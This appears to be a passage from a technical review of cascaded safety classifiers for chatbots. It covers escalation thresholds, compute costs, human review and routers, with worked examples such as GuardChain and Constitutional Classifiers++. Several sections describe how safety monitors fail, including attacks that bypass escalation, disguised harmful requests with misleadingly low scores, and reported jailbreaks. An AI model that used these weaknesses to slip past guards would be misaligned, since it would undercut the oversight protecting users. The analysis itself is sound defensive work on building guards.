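GuardChain does worse on familiar prompts than either of its main classifiers does alone. Adding just the filter to the word-count classifier lowers F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. The filter is the most likely cause, because it decides about 18% of prompts and no later stage can reverse its mistakes.

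On new sources, the first stage's confident errors, described earlier, lower the cascade's recall. Majhi and colleagues state that 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks (72%) bypassed escalation, but also that the network recovered 397 of those 2,307. Recovered attacks must have reached the network, so at most about 60% bypassed it. Recall was only about 40%, compared with 97.5% for the network alone. Widening the escalation band from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side of 0.5 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 on these sources and made almost no difference on the others.

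The cost saving is also smaller than reported. Majhi and colleagues estimate $3.58 per million requests on the new sources, compared with $6.80 for the network alone. They average the two stages' prices, weighted by the share of prompts each stage settles, but escalated prompts use the cheap stage too. The cost formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, a saving of 39% instead of 47%.

Passing only uncertain cases to a stronger model can reduce the load on that model's hardware but make users wait longer. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a guard for Chinese legal and compliance questions in which a word-count classifier on an ordinary processor settles every query that it judges with a confidence of at least 0.70. The rest go to a 322-million-parameter model on a specialized chip. In a live test, the classifier settled 123 of 130 queries. The cascade took 41.6 milliseconds on average,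 compared with 21.8 for the larger model alone, because the classifier itself takes about 39 milliseconds.

The cascade was right on 129 of the 130 queries (99.23%). That sample is too small to show that it beats the strong model, which was right on 98.85% of 607 queries. Chen chose the threshold by minimizing errors, with an extra penalty for false blocks and a limit on average delay. This suits a service whose users ask legitimate legal questions in alarming words, but an operator more worried about misses would put the extra penalty on those instead.

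### Polynomial probes: adding computation to the same score

A second stage can extend the first classifier instead of being a separate model. Oldfield and colleagues built probes that start with a linear score and can add terms for combinations of activations. In cascade mode, the program converts the linear score to a probability and stops if the result is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. With a τ of 0.5 it always stops at the linear probe, and with a τ of 0 it always uses every term.

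Suppose τ is 0.1 and the linear score is 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60. The second-order term adds 1.1, which raises the probability to 0.82, still inside the band. The third-order term adds 0.9, and the program stops at 0.92.

On WildGuardMix, the cascade performed about as well as the full probe, while using on average only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. However, every term uses the same activations from the same layer of the chatbot. If those activations contain no sign of harm, adding terms won't help, but a separate model might. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a last stage.

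### Anthropic's classifiers: a first stage that never blocks

The first stage of Anthropic's cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has only one threshold. It either allows an exchange or escalates it, and only the second stage can refuse. The first stage can therefore be much more sensitive than would be acceptable if it refused exchanges itself. The team set its threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which escalated about 10% of traffic. The second stage's threshold flags only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that stage clears nearly everything it receives.

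The reported compute figures fit the formula. The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of cases, so the average is 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier it replaced. A newer second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3 in that reduction, and the cascade itself accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

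Replacing the first stage with a linear probe saved much more compute, because the probe reuses activations that the chatbot computes anyway. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two pick up different signals. This system uses less than a fortieth of the single classifier's compute. The first generation added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The single classifier used about 50% more compute than the first generation, so the newest system should add roughly 1%.

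The evidence that the cascade did not weaken protection is encouraging but thin. Human testers found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without probes, and 2 in 226,000 on the single classifier. The rates are almost identical, but with only two cases the true rate for the single classifier could be several times higher or lower. Experts outside the bounty program also found jailbreaks that worked generally against this two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. (Fable 5's fallback goes the other way, since it hands a flagged request to a weaker model to answer.)

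### Review by people

Hu estimated how much human review could help by removing each model's least confident verdicts and measuring the error rate on the rest. No reviewers took part. The last column is calculated from his results, and random selection would give 50%.

| Model | Error rate, nothing reviewed | Least confident fifth reviewed | Least confident half reviewed | Errors that fall in the reviewed half |
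|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

OLMo has the second-lowest calibration error of the six but gains the least from review, because it makes many of its errors with high confidence. Ranking verdicts within each benchmark gave similar results, so the gains from review do not come from removing whole benchmarks on which a model performs poorly.

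Judging from its figures, Llama-3.1-8B is wrong on 60% of the half of cases where it is least confident, so reversing those verdicts would be more accurate than keeping them. Most of its errors are false blocks, and a higher threshold would probably remove many of them without any reviewer.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Gemma is wrong on 26% of the half of the texts it is least confident about. If reviewers took over those texts and were wrong on 10% of them, the overall error rate would fall from 17.3% to 9.2%, compared with 4.2% if they made no mistakes. Ten percent may be optimistic for hard cases, since the experts in the DICES dataset disagreed with the majority of raters on a third of conversations.

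Most services can't have people review half of all traffic. At a million requests a day and one minute per review, that would take over 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Ordinary traffic contains fewer doubtful texts than Hu's benchmarks, but a reviewer still can't answer within the seconds that a chatbot user expects to wait, so human review suits posts, reports and accounts better than live chat.

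In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict when a moderating language model is likely to be wrong. Hu describes its inputs as token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence. The predictor then assigns each text to the language model or a person, based on the likely error and the operating costs. Like SafeRoute, this method replaces a fixed band with a learned estimate, but it estimates only the first model's errors, not whether the next judge would do better. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending harder cases to reviewers with more expertise, which would also require predicting whether those reviewers would do better.

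A separate uncertainty threshold can send a prompt that is probably harmless to review and let a riskier one pass. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) sorts Bangla prompts into unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive. The guard refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise it marks the prompt for review if its uncertainty, one minus the highest of the three probabilities, is at least 0.45. A prompt with probabilities of 0.05 for unsafe, 0.50 for safe and 0.45 for sensitive goes to review despite a 95% chance of being harmless. One with 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 passes despite a 30% chance of being unsafe.

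In the tests, prompts sent to "review" received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, and no person reviewed them. The uncertainty rule therefore worked as a second way to block prompts. It may have added to the false refusals of dialect and misspelled prompts, which Hassan and Hossain name as the main remaining drawback.

### Whether the savings survive new kinds of request

A cascade has to beat both the expensive model and the cheap model used alone, including on requests unlike those the operator tuned it on. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested this for a router, a related kind of system that reads each request and chooses which of several chatbots should answer it.

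They compared the router with sending every request to a single chatbot, either the one that did best on the test data, which no operator could know in advance, or the one that did best on the training data. When the test requests came from categories of harm absent from training, the router always did worse than the chatbot that was best on the test data. It beat the chatbot that was best on the training data by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points of harm on average, but the median difference was zero. With a random split of the same requests, the router beat even the chatbot that was best on the test data.

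The tie occurred because, in 82% to 91% of the groups of chatbots tested, the router sent every request in new categories to the chatbot that the simple policy had chosen. Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the best cascade an operator could have chosen in advance was a single cheap model, and that even a perfect router could reduce harm on AgentDojo by at most two percentage points.

This evidence applies only partly to guards. The router had to decide before any model had produced an output, while a guard cascade can use the first guard's score. The chatbots differed in behavior as well as accuracy. But GuardChain has the same problem on familiar prompts, where its first classifier alone does better than the full cascade, and it loses most of its accuracy on new sources. An evaluation of a guard cascade should therefore test each stage alone, with thresholds fixed on the tuning data, and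 include harm categories absent from that data.

### What should trigger escalation

An operator could escalate texts whose verdict is uncertain, texts with even a slightly raised unsafe score, or texts on topics where a miss would be severe. These rules differ most on texts that the first classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In this invented comparison, the uncertainty rule escalates scores from 0.35 to 0.65, the score rule escalates scores of 0.02 or higher, and the severity rule escalates the same texts as the uncertainty rule plus every text about weapons.

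| Text | Score | Uncertainty rule | Score rule | Severity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request for help with a weapon | 0.03 | allowed | escalated | escalated |
| The same request, better disguised | 0.0005 | allowed | allowed | escalated if the topic is still recognizable |
| Harmless question about a frozen Linux process | 0.97 | blocked | escalated | blocked |

The uncertainty rule fails on all three texts. It is a reasonable way to use reviewers when misses and false blocks are equally bad and confident errors are rare, but attackers try to produce confident errors, which the rule does not send to reviewers.

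Anthropic's first stage follows the score rule. This rule catches harmful texts whose scores an attacker has lowered but not to near zero, and it lets the strong stage correct confident false blocks. However, it escalates more texts. At Anthropic's escalation rate of 10% and the 50-to-1 cost ratio used earlier, the average cost would be 6 units instead of 3.5.

The severity rule can catch the second text because it does not depend on the score. A classifier can recognize that a text is about nerve agents without judging what the user wants. OpenAI's small topic classifiers for biology and self-harm work in a similar way. The rule sends many harmless questions to the strong stage, so it is practical only for a few topics, and it fails if the attacker also hides the topic.

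If scores were calibrated and escalation cost 0.05, the cost rule would allow texts scoring below 0.0056 where a miss costs 9, and below 0.00005 where it costs 999. The second threshold would escalate the better-disguised weapons request. But few guards are likely to have reliable scores that close to zero, and disguised requests are written to get misleadingly low scores. For the most severe topics, escalating by topic is safer than relying on such a small threshold. For everything else, a low score threshold seems better.

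An operator can't tell from any of the rules how many harmful texts the first stage confidently allows, but can estimate this by also sending a random 1% of the allowed texts to the strong stage. This adds about 0.5 units to the average cost. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the first stage confidently allows 4% of that, a random sample of 10,000 allowed texts would contain only about four misses. The estimate therefore requires a lot of traffic, and a new attack could be in use for some time before it appears in the sample.
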